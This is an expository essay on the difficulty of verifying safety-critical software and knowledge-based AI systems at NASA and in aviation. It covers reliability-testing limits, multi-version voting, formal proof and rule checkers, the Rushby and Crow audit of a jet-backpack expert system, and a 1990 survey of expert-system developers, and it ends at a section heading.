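NASA classifies software mainly by its use. Class A is software for spacecraft that carry people, and class B includes software for uncrewed spacecraft. Class C includes software that supports missions from the ground, and classes D to F cover research, design and office work. Engineers decide separately whether a program is safety-critical. If it is, the project must meet extra requirements, including the structural coverage required for level A aviation software.

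NASA's largest projects must also have independent verification and validation, in which a team outside the project examines the software. This practice goes back to the Space Shuttle. After the 1986 Challenger accident, a review found that the company that wrote the Shuttle's main flight software was also doing the supposedly independent checks. NASA brought in a separate contractor in 1988. Within a few years, the Shuttle office wanted to save the $3.2 million a year this cost, arguing that its own process was mature enough.

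The National Research Council's *Independent Verification and Validation for Space Shuttle Flight Software* (1992) reported that outside teams checking the software had written or prompted 37 error reports since 1988. Twelve of the errors could have destroyed the Shuttle or killed its crew. One could have shut down all the main engines, and three others could have caused the loss of the Shuttle and crew if the crew had needed the backup software while aborting a launch. The developers' own process had missed all of these errors. The committee that wrote the report advised NASA to keep the independent checks.

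The committee's report is strong evidence that a careful process can leave fatal errors in conventional software, but it does not give a failure rate. The committee thought it impossible to assess the risk of a software accident accurately, and warned that finding fewer errors over time was not a valid measure of safety. New versions also brought new errors. In May 1992, a mismatch in numerical precision introduced by the latest update nearly ended the Shuttle Endeavour's attempt to reach a stranded satellite.

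### Dryden's starting point for knowledge-based systems

NASA's Dryden Flight Research Facility in California tested experimental aircraft that were often one of a kind. Duke (1988), in *Application of Flight Systems Methodologies to the Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems*, proposed Dryden's existing validation procedure as the starting point for AI as well.

Dryden's engineers sorted systems into three levels of their own. Level A covered systems whose failure could kill someone, endanger the public or lose a great deal of money. Level B covered systems whose failure could lose the mission, and level C covered those whose failure could only produce inaccurate results or waste resources. A level C system might need only simulations on an ordinary computer. Level B required a real-time simulation with a pilot at the controls, and level A generally required one that included the real flight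 hardware.

At every level, engineers recorded each unexpected behaviour in a discrepancy report. If cost or time kept them from fixing the cause, they had to present the problem as an "accepted risk". Engineers from outside the project examined the design and test results, and a safety panel decided whether the aircraft could fly.

Duke saw no fundamental reason to treat knowledge-based systems differently from other flight software. The systems of 1988 did not learn, and he considered them complex but predictable. He thought their developers relied on trial and error, as engineers did with any new technique, because the field was young. He suggested starting with a task that people understood well and could check by conventional methods, then expanding the system and the methods of checking together. He thought the biggest obstacle might be advocates who made the systems sound mysterious,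 because no safety panel would approve a system it did not understand.

His example was a rule-based autopilot that held an F-15 fighter at a chosen altitude. One rule moved the stick slightly forward if the aircraft was a little too high, and another moved it further if the error was large. The first version worked very well from some starting conditions and badly from many others. After several rounds of changes, the team had a written list of limits, such as staying within 50 feet of the target altitude and climbing or descending at no more than 100 feet per second. Trial and error had produced the written requirements and declared scope that most expert systems lacked.

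Testing was the harder part. The team needed at least eight tests at each flight condition, meaning each combination of speed and altitude. The complete autopilot would also control the aircraft's sideways motion and its speed. If each of these also needed eight tests, and every combination of tests mattered, the total would be 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 per flight condition, even without simulating broken equipment. A conventional autopilot needs fewer full simulations because engineers can analyse simplified mathematical models of it. Duke had no comparable tools for rules, and testing one part of a rule base by itself was difficult.

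Duke was describing a plan for an autopilot that had not yet flown. He chose a task that conventional software already did easily, so a success would have shown that a rule-based system could pass flight qualification, but not that it was worth using. He also accepted that a knowledge-based system need not give the best answer "as long as it never produces a wrong answer". A few hundred tests can't show that a program will never produce a wrong answer when it may fly for thousands of hours.

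### How long a test would have to run

Simple probability shows how much testing would be enough. Suppose that a program fails at a constant average rate of r failures per hour, and that nobody changes it during the test. The probability that it runs for T hours without failing is

exp(−rT),

where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. A program that fails at rate r will therefore fail at least once during the test with probability 1 − exp(−rT). A program with a higher rate is even more likely to fail. If the program under test gets through all T hours without a failure, 1 − exp(−rT) is the confidence that its true rate is below r.

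For 95 per cent confidence, exp(−rT) must equal 0.05, so rT must be about 3 and the test must last about 3/r hours. For a limit of one failure in 1,000 hours, this is 3,000 hours, or about four months. For one in 100,000 hours it is 34 years, and for one in 10 million it is 3,400 years. For the catastrophic-failure limit of one in a billion hours, it is 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years on one unit.

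Even with 1,000 copies running at once, the test would take 340 years. Littlewood and Strigini's fleet of 1,000 aircraft would fly about 100 million hours in 30 years. If the software never failed in that time, the fleet's record would support a failure rate of 3 per 100 million hours, which is 30 times the limit.

Butler and Finelli of NASA Langley calculated an even longer test time in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Their target was one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, which is ten times as strict as one failure in a billion hours. A program that just met it would fail on average once in 10 billion hours, so one unit would have to run for over 1.1 million years to produce a single failure.

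Finding and fixing errors during the test does not help much. Developers can track how the failure rate falls with each fix and extrapolate. Butler and Finelli did this for a program whose failure rate had dropped from 98 per cent of inputs after the first fix to less than 0.1 per cent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet their target after 23 fixes, but finding the last error alone would take about 340,000 years.

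Fixing errors improves reliability more and more slowly because the errors that show up often are fixed first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the errors each caused a failure only once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new error, and they argue that developers of safety-critical software need another long run without failures to be sure it hasn't.

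### Why several versions do not shorten the test

Engineers protect aircraft against hardware failures by installing several copies of a component and using the output that most of them agree on. They could extend this to software by having separate teams write three versions of the same program, so that the other two would override a mistake in one.

If the versions fail independently, voting makes the program far more reliable than any single version. Suppose each version gives a wrong answer on one input in a million. The vote goes wrong when at least two versions fail on the same input. There are three possible pairs, so the probability is about 3 × (1/1,000,000)², or 3 in a trillion. Butler and Finelli calculate that a program running once a second would then fail about once in 100 million hours. Each version needs only moderate reliability, which developers can verify by testing.

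John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who later chaired the Shuttle committee, tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. They collected 27 versions of one program and ran each on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 7 inputs in 10,000. Several versions failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict, and they rejected the assumption with 99 per cent confidence. Other researchers later confirmed the result.

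Software versions written by separate teams can contain different mistakes and still fail on the same input, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that 1 input in 100 is hard, and that every version fails on a tenth of the hard inputs and never on the rest. Each version then fails on 1 input in 1,000. If failures were independent across all inputs, two versions would fail together once in a million inputs. When their failures are independent only within the hard inputs, they fail together once in 10,000 inputs, a hundred times as often.

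Knight and Leveson's programs were much less reliable than flight software, and they had to be, because reliable versions would have produced too few failures to count. Butler and Finelli conclude that such experiments can disprove independence but can never establish it at the level of reliability aircraft need. If three versions each fail once in 10,000 hours and two of them fail together once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing will probably show no joint failure. An engineer who then assumed independence would calculate a failure rate more than 300 times too low. Measuring the rate of joint failures directly would take the same impossibly long test as before.

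Littlewood and Strigini accept that voting among several versions makes software more reliable than a single version, though by much less than if the versions failed independently. Knowledge-based systems may gain less from voting, since teams that consult the same specialists and handbooks are likely to leave the same gaps. If no handbook describes how the cooling loop behaves when it is very cold, three rule bases will all report a leak that isn't there, and voting won't catch the error.

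### Tests that miss the conditions of use

The calculation of 3 billion hours assumes that the test inputs are a fair sample of what the software will receive in service. Littlewood and Strigini make this a condition of any prediction from test results, and they knew of no way to calculate a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another. The assumption can fail for ordinary programs too, but the error is much larger for a brittle program, because it can be nearly perfect inside its scope and useless outside it.

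Suppose that a fraction q of the hours in service fall outside the system's scope. The overall failure rate is then

(1 − q) × (rate inside the scope) + q × (rate outside the scope).

Suppose the cooling-loop program never fails within its scope, but one hour in 100,000 is unusually cold and falls outside it. In a tenth of those cold hours, the program wrongly tells the crew to close the valves. Its overall failure rate is then one in a million per hour, which is 1,000 times the limit for catastrophic failures. If testers try only conditions within the program's scope, they will never see a failure, even after 3 billion hours. If they sample real conditions fairly, they need 300,000 hours, or 34 years, for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one cold hour.

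Engineers in other fields deal with rare conditions by adding a margin. A beam that holds twice the expected load will almost certainly hold a load slightly above it. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this reasoning depends on small changes in conditions having small effects, and that software does not guarantee this. The flow threshold in the cooling-loop program is an example.

Simulation has made long tests much faster. Ten thousand computers, each simulating the software 1,000 times faster than real time, would cover 3 billion hours in under two weeks. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back at their argument and agreed that faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible. They thought that doubts about the test itself then became more important, such as whether the method of judging each answer could be trusted completely.

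This is a serious difficulty for expert systems. The specialists in MYCIN's blind trial rejected many of even the best doctor's prescriptions, so nobody could have built an automatic judge from their opinions. A minimum competency requirement, such as the trim limits for SRI's loading program, avoids the problem because a computer can check it billions of times. The simulator remains a weak point, because tests can include the cold coolant only if the simulator's developers think of it.

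### What other evidence can add

Besides test results, regulators consider how a program was written, who checked it, and how earlier programs written by the same method turned out. It seems reasonable that this other evidence should reduce the amount of testing needed, and statistics offers a way to calculate by how much.

Bayesian statistics combines what someone believed before a test with the test's results. Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who starts with no opinion about a program. After it has run for T hours without failing, this observer should give it a 50 per cent chance of running for another T hours without failing. Earlier evidence can improve those odds, but how much depends on how strong it is. After 1,000 hours of testing, an observer can claim even odds of a million hours without a failure only if they believed practically the same thing before the test.

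A good development process justifies some of this belief. If a method has produced a sufficiently reliable program n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will succeed again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes this is 11/12, so the next program still has about an 8 per cent chance of falling short. The calculation also assumes that the next project resembles the earlier ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure that similarity. The good record of conventional flight software is therefore weak evidence that a rule-based system will be reliable, even if its developers follow the same procedures.

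By 2011, Littlewood and Strigini were more interested in evidence that a program contains no errors. Thorough checking and mathematical proof aim to remove every error, so they support a claim of perfection more naturally than a claim about a particular failure rate. Suppose engineers have good reason to be 90 per cent sure that a program is perfect, and it then runs for 10,000 hours without failing. The chance that it fails in the next 10,000 hours is at most about 2.6 per cent, whatever its failure rate would be if it were imperfect. Without the evidence of perfection, the chance would be 50 per cent.

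This is a large improvement, but a limit of one failure in a billion hours allows only a 0.001 per cent chance of failure over the same period. To meet that limit with the same test, the engineers would have to be about 99.996 per cent sure beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody collected the data that could justify such figures, for example on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. Even a perfect program only meets its requirements, and those may omit a condition such as cold coolant.

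Small doubts also limit what an expert's judgement can contribute. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, study how to turn an expert's confidence into a cautious claim about reliability. If an expert is 99 per cent confident that an emergency shutdown system fails no more than once in 100,000 uses, the most cautious assumption about the other 1 per cent is that the system always fails. The chance of failure at the next use could then be as high as 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00001, or about 1 in 100, and almost all of that comes from the expert's doubt.

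Some engineers are more optimistic about quantifying software reliability. Schneidewind (1997), in *Reliability Modeling for Safety-Critical Software*, argues that reliability predictions can increase trust in safety-critical software, and used the Shuttle's flight software to develop rules for when to stop testing. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, maintains that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. These claims are compatible with the testing calculation, which rules out direct proof only at extreme reliability levels. Littlewood and Strigini objected to being credited with a fixed numerical limit for all software. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence its developers can gather.

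The practical disagreement is over what regulators should do when testing cannot confirm that software meets the required failure rate. Some engineers cite this limit to defend DO-178C, which prescribes good practice without estimating a failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini reply that the uncertainty remains whether or not anyone calculates it, and that calculating it at least shows when confidence is low.

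A third option is to design the aircraft or plant so that its safety does not depend on nearly perfect software. Under British nuclear guidelines of the early 1990s, engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 uses, so a plant needed other protection as well. Engineers could use a knowledge-based system under such a rule if a simple, separate device limited the harm the system could do. Without that device, the system has to meet requirements that expert systems also could not meet on the space station.

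### A 2026 proposal for certifying AI

Neural networks, the type of program behind language models, make these problems harder because they have no readable rules to trace. Aviation authorities are writing separate rules for AI. Levy and Perl, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, propose a statistical certificate that uses aviation's one-in-a-billion limit and requires no access to the network's inner workings.

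In their procedure, a public authority first sets the highest acceptable probability of failure and the range of conditions the certificate will cover. The developer then estimates the probability of failure within that range. For a car's automatic brakes, the developer would start with photographs in which the system correctly detects a pedestrian. A tool called RoMA makes many slightly altered copies of each photograph, for example with glare or a scratched lens, and records the network's confidence in its leading wrong answer for each copy. It fits a bell curve to these values and uses the curve to estimate the chance that the network would choose a wrong answer. A second tool, gRoMA, averages the results over many photographs and adds a margin for sampling error.

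The proposal makes the authority state openly how much risk it accepts and under what conditions. This agrees with the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), which argues that no system is dependable under all conditions, so a useful claim of dependability must be explicit. RoMA is also fast. On small aircraft collision-avoidance networks, it took under 16 minutes to come within 1 per cent of results that took an exact method hours to calculate.

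Accuracy is much harder to achieve for probabilities of one in a billion. On a bell curve, an event that rare lies about six standard deviations from the average, where an ordinary sample contains no data. RoMA's estimate there depends on the curve keeping its shape far beyond the measurements, the kind of extrapolation Butler and Finelli warned against. In one test, where a language model read text with typing errors, RoMA estimated the network's reliability at 94.44 per cent, and the true figure was 94.61. The gap of 0.17 percentage points is small for most purposes but 1.7 million times larger than one in a billion.

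The margin for sampling error causes a second problem. Levy and Perl calculate it with Hoeffding's inequality, which they admit is very cautious. To establish with 99 per cent confidence that the chance of error is at most one in a billion, it would require about 2.3 billion billion photographs, even if the estimated chance of error were zero for every photograph. Counting failures, as in the testing calculation, would take about 4.6 billion independent trials without a failure. The braking system is a worked example of the procedure, and Levy and Perl leave certifying a real system to future work.

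The certificate also covers only the agreed conditions. If they did not include extreme weather, the measured failure rate does not apply in extreme weather. Levy and Perl would add a runtime monitor, a simple component that checks the network and overrides it when a limit is crossed. The monitor would have to detect that the weather was outside the certified range and stop the car safely.

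## What code inspection and formal proof have found in rule-based systems

Running a program for thousands of hours cannot show that it will almost never fail, so engineers also read its code and try to prove that it has certain properties. Rushby and Crow (1990), in *Evaluation of an Expert System for Fault Detection, Isolation, and Recovery*, tried both methods on a small rule-based program and found errors that could have endangered an astronaut if the program had flown.

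The program was a prototype for the Manned Maneuvering Unit, a jet backpack that let astronauts fly free of the Space Shuttle. Engineers at McDonnell Douglas wrote it to see whether AI could handle the backpack's faults. They meant it only as a demonstration and had not tested it exhaustively. They and NASA still gave Rushby and Crow the code, knowing that the review might be critical.

### The backpack and its 104 rules

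The backpack moves by releasing nitrogen through 24 small thrusters. The astronaut steers with hand controllers, and an electronic control box selects the thrusters to fire for each command. Side A and side B each have a control box and 12 thrusters, and normally work together. If one side fails, the other can fly the backpack alone in a backup mode. If that fails too, the Shuttle has to rescue the astronaut.

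On the real backpack, nothing showed the astronaut which side had failed, so the astronaut had to pick one at random and test it in backup mode. The prototype automated the search:

1. Compare the thrusters that each control box has switched on with the ones that the astronaut's command calls for. If they differ, suspect that side.
2. Test both sides in backup mode, starting with the suspect.
3. If both pass, use the side that was not the suspect. If only one passes, use that one. If neither passes, tell the astronaut to call for help.

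The developers wrote the program in CLIPS, the NASA rule language. A typical rule covers a command to pitch (rotate head over heels) in the positive direction, for which side A should switch on two thrusters, B1 and F3. The rule applies when both sides are on, positive pitch is the only command, and at least one of B1 and F3 is off or another thruster on side A is on. It then records a failure and makes side A the suspect. Of the 104 rules, 73 list the correct thrusters for different commands and modes, 14 choose which side to use, seven check the gas tanks and thrusters, and ten print messages and run the demonstration.

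Rushby and Crow read the rules, ran a tool that checks CLIPS programs for suspicious features, and then tested the program. They sorted the possible inputs into 11 groups, such as "no command" or "one command, with side A broken in both modes and side B working in backup". The program should treat all inputs in a group alike. They wrote a generator that produced thousands of test cases, and the program failed in four of the groups.

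### The serious errors

When the astronaut gives no command, every thruster should be off. A thruster that is on is a dangerous fault because it pushes an astronaut who is not steering. The program has rules for this case, but they send it into an endless loop, and it never reports the fault. A CLIPS program can run forever if its rules keep activating one another.

The program also goes wrong when two commands arrive together, such as pitching and moving sideways. The real control boxes accept such combinations, but each of the prototype's thruster rules requires every other command to be absent, so none of them can fire. The program has no rule for confirming that a side has passed its test, and treats a side as healthy whenever no rule has found a fault. It therefore reports that both sides are working normally without having tested either. A Prolog version of MYCIN's leukaemia rule would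 make the same mistake by treating an untested patient as one who had tested negative.

The third error was harder to find because the program appeared to work. Rushby and Crow wanted to confirm that it carried out its steps in the right order, but they could not see from the rules how it detected a side that was broken in backup mode. Once the program suspects side A, it switches side B off so that it can test side A alone. A rule that declares side A good is then immediately ready to fire. If side A is still switching on the wrong thrusters, a rule that declares it faulty becomes ready at the same moment. The fault rule has to fire first, because it then removes the other rule from the agenda.

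The fault rule fired first only because the developers had typed it earlier in the file, and their version of CLIPS happened to fire earlier rules first when nothing else determined the order. When Rushby and Crow moved the rules for choosing a side ahead of the rules for testing, the program marked side A as suspect, never tested it, and declared it fit to use. The CLIPS documentation warned programmers not to rely on the order of rules in the file, so a new version of CLIPS could have broken the program without anyone changing a rule.

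The failures in the other two groups were milder. In both, the program reported a diagnosis before testing the second side, but then tested that side and recovered correctly. The audit also found smaller errors. Four rules for the automatic stabiliser required the stabiliser to be off, two rules had the same name, and one rule recorded the fact "checking thruster" where the others used "checking thrusters".

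### Fifteen hundred lines against a hundred

Rushby and Crow checked their understanding of the program by rewriting it in BASIC, a simple conventional language, leaving out the seven rules for tanks and thrusters. The remaining 97 rules took up 1,467 lines without comments or blank lines, and the BASIC version took about 100 lines. The BASIC version also reported an error when it received no command or more than one.

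Most of the difference comes from repetition. CLIPS at that time had no parameterised procedures, which let a programmer write code once and reuse it with different values. The developers therefore wrote out 72 nearly identical rules, and rearranging the thrusters would have meant editing a large share of them. The comparison is a little unfair to CLIPS, since Rushby and Crow already knew from the CLIPS version exactly what the BASIC version had to do, and they had not checked the BASIC version on every command.

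They concluded that languages like CLIPS were unsuitable for handling faults in critical systems. They mainly objected to the common claim that rules are declarative, meaning that a reader can understand them without following how the inference engine runs them, and called it "a dangerous, but widespread, delusion". They doubted that any known technique could assure the reliability of a CLIPS program large enough to do the backpack's real job, and advised NASA to re-examine every rule-based program it intended for critical use.

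These are strong conclusions to draw from one small prototype, and Rushby and Crow admit several limits. The task was poorly suited to rules because it was a fixed sequence of tests and switches. They did not consider the program to be AI, since it looked up answers in a table and never searched for a solution. They also accept that a disciplined programmer can write well-structured code in CLIPS. But they point out that most of the examples in the standard CLIPS textbook were of the same kind, so other "expert systems" at NASA might be too.

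It is hard to say how much the language is to blame. The developers could have fixed the order with salience, CLIPS's priority number for rules, but they were already using eight levels, enough to trigger a warning from the checking tool, and would have needed more. Rushby and Crow suggested a test mode that puts rules of equal priority in random order, which would have exposed the error quickly. Current versions of CLIPS include a random strategy.

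### How badly a system may perform

Someone could have specified the backpack program's job completely, but this is not true of most expert systems. In 1988, Rushby proposed a way to write useful requirements for them. Service requirements cover the conventional parts, such as input formats and speed. A desired competency requirement describes how well the system should do its job and may have to stay vague, for instance "diagnose faults as well as the factory's experts". A minimum competency requirement must state exactly how badly the system is allowed to perform.

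SRI's planner plans how to load army vehicles onto transport aircraft. Its desired requirement is vague because nobody can define the best plan, but its minimum requirement, that the aircraft stays balanced, can be checked with arithmetic. A checking program multiplies each weight by its distance from a reference point, adds the results, and divides by the total weight to find the centre of gravity.

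In an invented example, an aircraft weighs 60 tonnes without its cargo and balances at the reference point. It carries two 15-tonne vehicles, one 6 metres ahead of that point and one 6 metres behind, so it is still balanced at take-off. After the rear vehicle has left by parachute, the centre of gravity is (15 × 6) / 75 = 1.2 metres forward. If the limit is 1 metre, the plan fails. The checker has to repeat this calculation for every stage of unloading, but it does not have to assess whether the plan is a good one.

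This division also settles a dispute about how strict tests should be. In *Validation and Verification of Expert Systems*, a paper about NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, Gilstrap argues that nobody can reasonably expect an expert system to pass every test, because human experts make mistakes too. That standard is sensible for the quality of a loading plan, but a plan that unbalances the aircraft is unacceptable however good the others are.

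Some tasks allow only partial minimum requirements. Rushby's example is a system that classifies approaching aircraft as friendly or hostile. The rules already contain everything known about telling them apart, so there is no independent standard to check the rules against. Developers can still require the system to always treat an aircraft as hostile if its weapons radar has locked on.

Rushby and Crow suggest that a system that handles faults must at least detect every fault of a stated kind, report no false ones, leave the equipment in a safe state, and never make it unsafe while looking for the fault. The backpack program's design risked breaking the last requirement. The program first tests the failed side in backup mode, but Rushby and Crow thought that a side that had failed in normal use would almost certainly fail in backup mode too. The astronaut would then be flying on the wrong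 thrusters during the test. They thought it safer to switch to the other side straight away and try the failed one only as a last resort.

### Proving that a limit holds

A checking program can reject a bad loading plan only after the planner has produced it, whereas a mathematical proof would show that the planner can never produce one. Rushby illustrates the proof method with a textbook program that packs groceries.

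Suppose a bag breaks at 30 pounds. Large items weigh up to 4 pounds, and medium and small items up to 2 pounds. A bag is full when it holds 6 large, 12 medium or 24 small items. One rule puts a large item into a bag that is empty or holds only large items, as long as it is not full. A second does the same for medium items. A third puts a small item into any bag that is not full. The shop sells six products, so testing every possible order of up to 100 items would take about 8 × 10⁷⁷ runs.

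The proof needs two steps. An empty bag weighs less than 30 pounds, so the program starts in a safe state. It then remains to show that no rule can turn a safe bag into an unsafe one:

- **Large items.** A bag that is not full holds at most five, weighing 20 pounds. One more makes 24, which is safe.
- **Medium items.** A bag that is not full holds at most eleven, weighing 22 pounds. One more makes 24, which is safe.
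- **Small items.** A bag with fourteen can weigh 28 pounds and is still not full. One more makes 30, and the bag breaks.

The failed step shows which rule to fix. Because the argument covers each rule separately, it holds whatever order the rules fire in, but it can't establish anything that depends on that order. Rushby and Crow hoped to show this way that the backpack program carried out its steps correctly, but they had to give up when they found that its success depended on where the rules appeared in the file.

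For longer arguments, engineers can use theorem provers, programs that check each step of a proof. Rushby and his colleagues used one on a well-known method for synchronizing several computers' clocks and found major flaws in the proof published in a journal. Rushby thought much of the benefit came from having to state every assumption explicitly for the program.

### What automatic checkers find and miss

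Proofs took a lot of work, so developers of expert systems relied more on tools that search a knowledge base for suspicious patterns. These tools look for rules with the same conditions but contradictory conclusions, rules that a more general rule makes unnecessary, rules that form a loop, and combinations of values that no rule covers. One rule set that Rushby discusses covered readings above and below 6, but in one situation it had no rule for a reading of exactly 6.

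Many of the early checkers compared only two rules at a time. Rushby gives an abstract example of what they miss, which fits the invented cooling loop:

1. If the flow is low or the reservoir level is falling, then suspect a leak.
2. If the flow is low or the pump is hot, then suspect the pump.
3. If there is a suspected leak, then close the valves.
4. If there is a suspected pump fault, then keep the valves open.

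A checker that compares rules in pairs finds no contradiction, because rules 3 and 4 have different conditions. But a low flow triggers all four rules, and the program advises the crew both to close the valves and to keep them open. Later tools searched larger sets of rules for such conflicts. Even these tools can look for gaps only among the values that appear in the rules. The cooling-loop program has no entry for temperature, so no checker would detect that it lacks a rule for cold coolant.

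Checkers also raise false alarms, so a person has to examine every warning. *Verification and Validation and Artificial Intelligence* (Menzies and Pecheur, 2004) reproduces Alun Preece's figures for five real expert systems. Real errors were behind 20 of 24 warnings about circular rules, 33 of 75 about missing rules, and 14 of 73 about rules that repeated others.

In the backpack program, the output of the CLIPS tool revealed the duplicated rule name and the typing slips. Rushby and Crow needed test runs and experiments to understand the serious errors.

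Rushby suspected that the problems checkers find are symptoms of a bad way to store knowledge. He describes two programs for diagnosing faults in a satellite's power supply. An engineer wrote the first program's 110 rules by hand. A checker found seven problems in them, and the program correctly diagnosed 10 of 14 simulated failures. The second program's 75 rules were generated automatically from a model of how the power supply works. The checker found no problems in them, and the program diagnosed all 14 failures and took half as long to develop. Fourteen cases are too few to establish how reliable either program was, but they support Rushby's view that people should write and review a model and have a machine generate the rules.

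### Rewriting the rules as conventional software

Another approach is to work out the knowledge as rules and then write the final program in an ordinary programming language. Johnson reports that engineers generally recommended either throwing away any quick prototype or using it as a working specification for the real system. Langley took its cockpit control panel from rules to C, but this was a single simple system that had not yet flown when she wrote.

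Recoding a rule-based system as a conventional program removes several of the weaknesses that Rushby and Crow found. The program states the order of its steps, its compiler catches many mistyped names, and testers can measure structural coverage. But recoding does not correct errors in the knowledge. The BASIC version of the backpack program still tests the failed side in backup mode, because Rushby and Crow copied the original procedure faithfully.

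The prototype also makes a poor specification if nobody has checked it. A programmer translating the backpack's rules into C would have had to decide which of two rules goes first when both are ready to run. The rules don't specify that order, so the programmer would have had to know what the developers intended.

### The case that AI software can be verified

Menzies and Pecheur, writing when Pecheur worked at a NASA research centre, were more optimistic. They agreed that conventional testing falls short for complex AI software, but argued that enough other methods are readily available. They ranked the methods from weakest to strongest results as testing, monitoring a program as it runs, analysing its code without running it, model checking, and theorem proving. Methods with stronger results tend to demand more expertise.

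Monitoring compares a program's behavior with properties stated in advance. NASA researchers applied it to the 35,000-line program that controlled K9, an experimental planetary rover. They found a flaw in how the program interpreted its plans, and the flaw appeared in field tests before anyone fixed it.

Model checking automatically explores every reachable state of a simplified model of a program to find violations of a stated property. If the checker finds a violation, it shows the sequence of events that leads to it. NASA's Kennedy Space Center used model checking on a diagnostic model of a plant for making rocket propellant from the atmosphere of Mars. The model had about 10⁵⁰ possible states, and the checker processed it in less than a minute because every state was within three steps of the start. The method can become impractical when the chains of events are long.

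Another reason the propellant plant's model was easy to check is that the diagnostic program worked directly from an explicit description of the plant, which a translator could convert for the model checker. Menzies and Pecheur see this as an advantage of AI systems that reason from models, since engineers can check the same description the system runs on. They largely agree with Rushby, who wanted models instead of unsupported rules for critical work. They say little in defence of simple rule bases, which they regard as an earlier stage of the field.

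They also describe how much work these methods took in 2004. To use a model checker, someone had to write a model of the program and a precise statement of each property, run the checker, and simplify the model if the run took too long. Even a simple requirement could be awkward to state. For example, they say the rule that a lift's doors must never open more than twice between two floors takes two lines of nested symbols in the logic that model checkers use. Researchers had made templates to help people write such statements. When a NASA team checked part of the Remote Agent, software that later controlled a space probe, building the model took far longer than the rest of the work. Theorem proving needed so much skill that it was still mostly an academic exercise.

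### Cheaper proofs and missing requirements

Formal proof now takes much less human work than it did then. The project to verify seL4, the core of an operating system, finished in 2009 and took about 20 person-years. AI models can now write many proofs, and a separate program checks every step.

This weakens one of the main practical objections to proving properties of knowledge-based systems. Rushby recommended saving proof for the most critical properties partly because it was expensive, and Johnson called it an expensive step that life-critical systems nevertheless needed. If a machine can write the proofs, engineers could try to prove that every release of a rule base meets a minimum competency requirement. They could also try to prove that the program always stops and that its result never depends on the order of its rules. Attempts to prove those two properties for the backpack program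 would have failed, and the failures could have led its developers to the endless loop and the hidden dependence on order.

Many of the properties that people prove about software libraries are the same for every program. A common example is that the program never reads or writes outside its allocated memory, which people can require without knowing what the program is for. But "Never declare a side of the backpack good without testing it" is a requirement for one machine, and somebody who understands that machine has to write it or at least recognise that it is right.

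Expert-system developers often skipped that work. Gilstrap writes that Goddard's development method recommended written requirements but did not require them, and that developers usually knew enough to write them only after trying a prototype in the field. Goddard planned to require them for its most critical projects, because verification and validation are impossible without them. An AI model can draft requirements from the rules or the documentation, but the draft may repeat their mistakes. For example, the backpack program's documented procedure included the risky test of the failed side, so a proof that the program followed the procedure would not have flagged the test as an error.

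With machine-written proofs, engineers also lose some of the understanding that Rushby valued. He trusted his clock proof as much for what he had learned by working with the theorem prover as for the prover's acceptance of the result. Engineers who receive a finished proof still have to study its assumptions. To prove that the cooling-loop program never advises closing the valves on a sound loop, a machine would need a description of how the coolant behaves. If that description left out temperature, the proof could succeed even though the program would still report a leak when the coolant was cold.

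## What developers and users of expert systems reported

Rushby and Crow's audit covered one small prototype. Around the same time, engineers from IBM and NASA's Johnson Space Center asked people at NASA, other government agencies and private companies how they built and checked their expert systems. NASA expected to use expert systems heavily on Space Station Freedom, its planned station, and the engineers wanted to know whether the station's rules for checking software would suit such systems. They reported to NASA in *Expert system verification and validation survey, delivery 4* (1990). Kelley, Hamilton and Culbert later summarised the answers in *Knowledge-Based System V&V in the Space Station Freedom Program* and went through the station's rules one by one.

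### Seventy answers to a questionnaire

Seventy people replied, of whom 93 per cent were developers and only about five were users. Three-quarters of the systems did some kind of diagnosis, mostly in aerospace, and seven in ten were already in operation. The systems were small by the standards of flight software, averaging 23 person-months of work each.

Fifty-two per cent of the systems had no documented requirements. Developers mostly learned what a system should do by consulting an expert, and many used a prototype to work out the rest. A project run this way could not provide the traceability that DO-178C requires.

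Thirty-nine per cent of respondents put the accuracy of their system below 90 per cent. Most had expected it to do at least as well as the human expert, but 75 per cent said it was less accurate than expected, and 62 per cent said it was less accurate than the expert. Users were more likely than developers to report both shortfalls. Half of the respondents estimated that their system covered between 60 and 95 per cent of the problems in its field, so cases outside its scope would turn up in ordinary use.

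An accuracy of 90 per cent is far below what aviation demands. A cockpit program that makes one diagnosis an hour at that accuracy would be wrong, on average, once every ten hours. Even if each mistake only slightly increased the crew's workload, that would be 100 times the limit for such failures, which is one in 1,000 hours.

Yet 96 per cent of those who gave an opinion thought their expert system was at least as reliable as a typical conventional program, and 51 per cent thought it was more reliable. The answers need not contradict each other, because a program can run for months without crashing and still be wrong one time in ten. Respondents may also have had some very unreliable conventional programs in mind, and developers were rating their own work. In a later paper, *Experiences in Improving the State of the Practice in Verification and Validation*, French, Culbert and Hamilton,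 two of whom were also authors of the survey, admit that they could not tell whether the systems were poor or the expectations too high.

The questionnaire also listed known difficulties and asked which ones people had met:

| Difficulty | Respondents who cited it |
|---|---|
| Judging how much the tests cover | 63% |
| Checking that the knowledge is right | 60% |
| Complexity of the problem | 40% |
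| Analysing response time | 33% |
| Dividing the system into modules | 27% |
| Keeping track of versions and changes | 20% |
| Certification | 11% |
| Understanding the system | 10% |

Projects spent about a quarter of their effort on verification and validation. In 59 per cent of the answers, the expert had read through the knowledge base. For each method of checking, at least one project relied on that method alone, so some systems had no test runs.

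### What the interviews added

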